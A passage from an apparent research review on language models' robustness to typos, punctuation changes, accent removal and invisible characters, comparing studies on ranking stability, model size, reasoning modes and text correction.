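In Brittlebench, edits changed models' scores by different amounts, which can make a benchmark less useful for comparing models. A single edit changed the order of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models and counts any change in order, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores.

The rank correlation between the models' old and new orders gives a better idea of how much changed. With no solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Typos therefore changed the order moderately, about as much as swapping the first model with the second, the third with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth, which would give a correlation of 0.83. With solved examples in the prompt, the correlation for typos rose to 0.95, about what a single swap between neighbours would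 give.

Rankings also change when a test uses different questions. Researchers could find out how much more the edits change them by comparing these correlations with those between rankings on two samples of unaltered questions.

### Typo rates in different studies

Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. By comparison, Michel and Neubig found 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words in English Reddit comments that they had selected for being unusual.

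*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used lower rates and errors common in French. The study made two altered versions of 4,200 questions by removing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removing accents ("ecole" for "école") or adding typos from the French keyboard. The heavier version changed about 5% of words when removing apostrophes and 10% when removing accents or adding typos.

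Three Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points on the heavier version. Typos lowered scores the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. For four of the six models, the overall loss was not statistically significant. Most of the newly wrong answers were on questions where the model had given its top two options similar probabilities, so a small edit was enough to change its choice.

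Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, put typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and tested open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as the typo rate rose, and Phi-3.5-mini's fell most. On GPQA, typos made little consistent difference, perhaps because the questions were so hard that the models often got them wrong even without typos.

| Study | Model | Words with typos | Loss in points |
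|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models | 10% | 0.9 to 4.0 |
| Kodavali and Singh | Phi-3.5-mini, on MMLU | Up to 50% | 10.6 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 50% | 4.3 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | About 50% | 7.5 |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | About 50% | 9.3 |

The studies used different questions, languages and typo generators, so the table is only a rough guide. If the loss were proportional to the number of typos, Claude Opus 4.5 would lose about 0.2 points with typos in 2% of words. Romanou and colleagues found that the loss doesn't grow at a constant rate, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

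Combining edits can lower accuracy much more than single edits do. When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits to the same MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, and the result depended on the order of the edits. Real messages can also contain several kinds of error, but probably not in such extreme combinations.

### Does a larger model cope better?

Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between size and robustness. Typos lowered the score of Phi-4, the largest model they tested, by 9.8 points on a test of multi-step reasoning, while some much smaller models improved slightly. But a small model that does little better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. The models also came from different developers, and Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models did badly because much of their training text was artificial and contained few errors.

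Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. In the French tests, the loss on the heavier version fell from 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B to 0.7 for Qwen3-32B, and from 1.3 points for Gemma 3-4B to 0.6 for Gemma 3-27B. In Brittlebench, the loss from the worst word-level edit was 9.3 points for Qwen3-4B, 8.5 for Qwen3-8B and 7.5 for Qwen3-32B. Larger models within a family seem to lose fewer points from these edits, although the differences are small.

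Losses in percentage points can understate how much more robust a more accurate model is. Under the worst word-level edit, Llama 3.1-8B lost 22% of its correct answers and Llama 3.3-70B lost 11%, although their accuracy fell by fairly similar amounts (9.4 and 7.5 percentage points).

A larger model isn't necessarily more robust on every measure. Yu and colleagues also measured negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. On the heavier version, it rose by 0.023 for Qwen3-32B and by 0.018 for Qwen3-14B, although the larger model lost less accuracy. A developer who uses these probabilities to decide when a person should check an answer would need to test them separately from accuracy.

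Zhuo and colleagues found a much clearer effect of model size with extreme edits. Their method, meant to deter cheating in online exams, inserts an invisible character after every visible one, so a question looks normal on the screen but becomes scrambled when a student pastes it into a chatbot. Larger models did consistently better than smaller ones in the same family, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did far better than Llama models.

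This experiment also helps explain why misspellings cause errors. In a separate test, Zhuo and colleagues split clean problems into single-character tokens without adding any characters. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, but from 58.9% to 24.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models can therefore read text in very small pieces, and broken tokens alone don't explain most of the damage that the invisible characters do to them.

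Models seem to learn some of this ability in ordinary training. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at different stages of its training and gave it the same text split into unusual tokens. The unusual tokens changed the model's internal activations less as training went on, except in the last layer.

### Does reasoning help?

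Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on three of the most damaging word-level edits. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning therefore reduced the loss slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

These scores are much higher than Claude Opus 4.5's 78.6% in the main results, and the losses are smaller. One reason is that this analysis gives every question equal weight, so large tests count for more. It also leaves out replies that the program couldn't extract an answer from. If edits make such replies more common, the main results partly measure formatting failures.

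Results also differ on whether reasoning helps. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to keyboard typos in its thinking mode than with reasoning switched off. But Zhuo and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better on GSM8K in thinking mode when one invisible character was added after each visible one. It scored 57.5% with thinking and 43.4% without, compared with 95.6% and 94.1% on the clean text. With two invisible characters, both modes scored 7% or less.

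How the model uses its reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons. In non-thinking mode, the Qwen3 model wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem in about two-thirds of its replies without being asked. It solved about half of those problems and a third of the others. Asking it to remove the odd characters before solving the problem raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one example raised accuracy to 78.8%. This is better than thinking mode achieved without such help. The method should be most useful when the noise is obvious, as it was here, because a model may not detect a subtle typo.

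Correcting the text beforehand can help too. Yu and colleagues used LanguageTool to correct only apostrophes, accents and keyboard typos, which raised accuracy on the heavier French version by 0.2 to 0.9 points, depending on the model. Peters and Martins had found that two general correctors made translations of Reddit comments worse, so limiting a corrector to a few known types of error may be safer.

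### Standard definitions of the edits

Even simple edits are hard to compare between studies, because each team usually writes its own program for them. *perturber*, a tool from IBM, offers 68 edits with fixed definitions. A researcher chooses an edit, its settings and a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. In tests of the rule-based edits, the same edit, settings and seed always produced the same text. Edits that use a language model, such as paraphrases, can vary between runs.

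The tool also includes optional versions of ten Brittlebench edits, so researchers can repeat parts of that test on newer models. This would be useful because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which they released in 2025.

Shared definitions solve only part of the problem. IBM's tool deliberately doesn't prescribe a standard set of edits or error rates, so two teams using the same typo program can get very different results if one alters 5% of the words and the other 50%. The tool's catalogue marks which edits an ordinary user could plausibly make, but these include look-alike letters from other alphabets as well as common typos.
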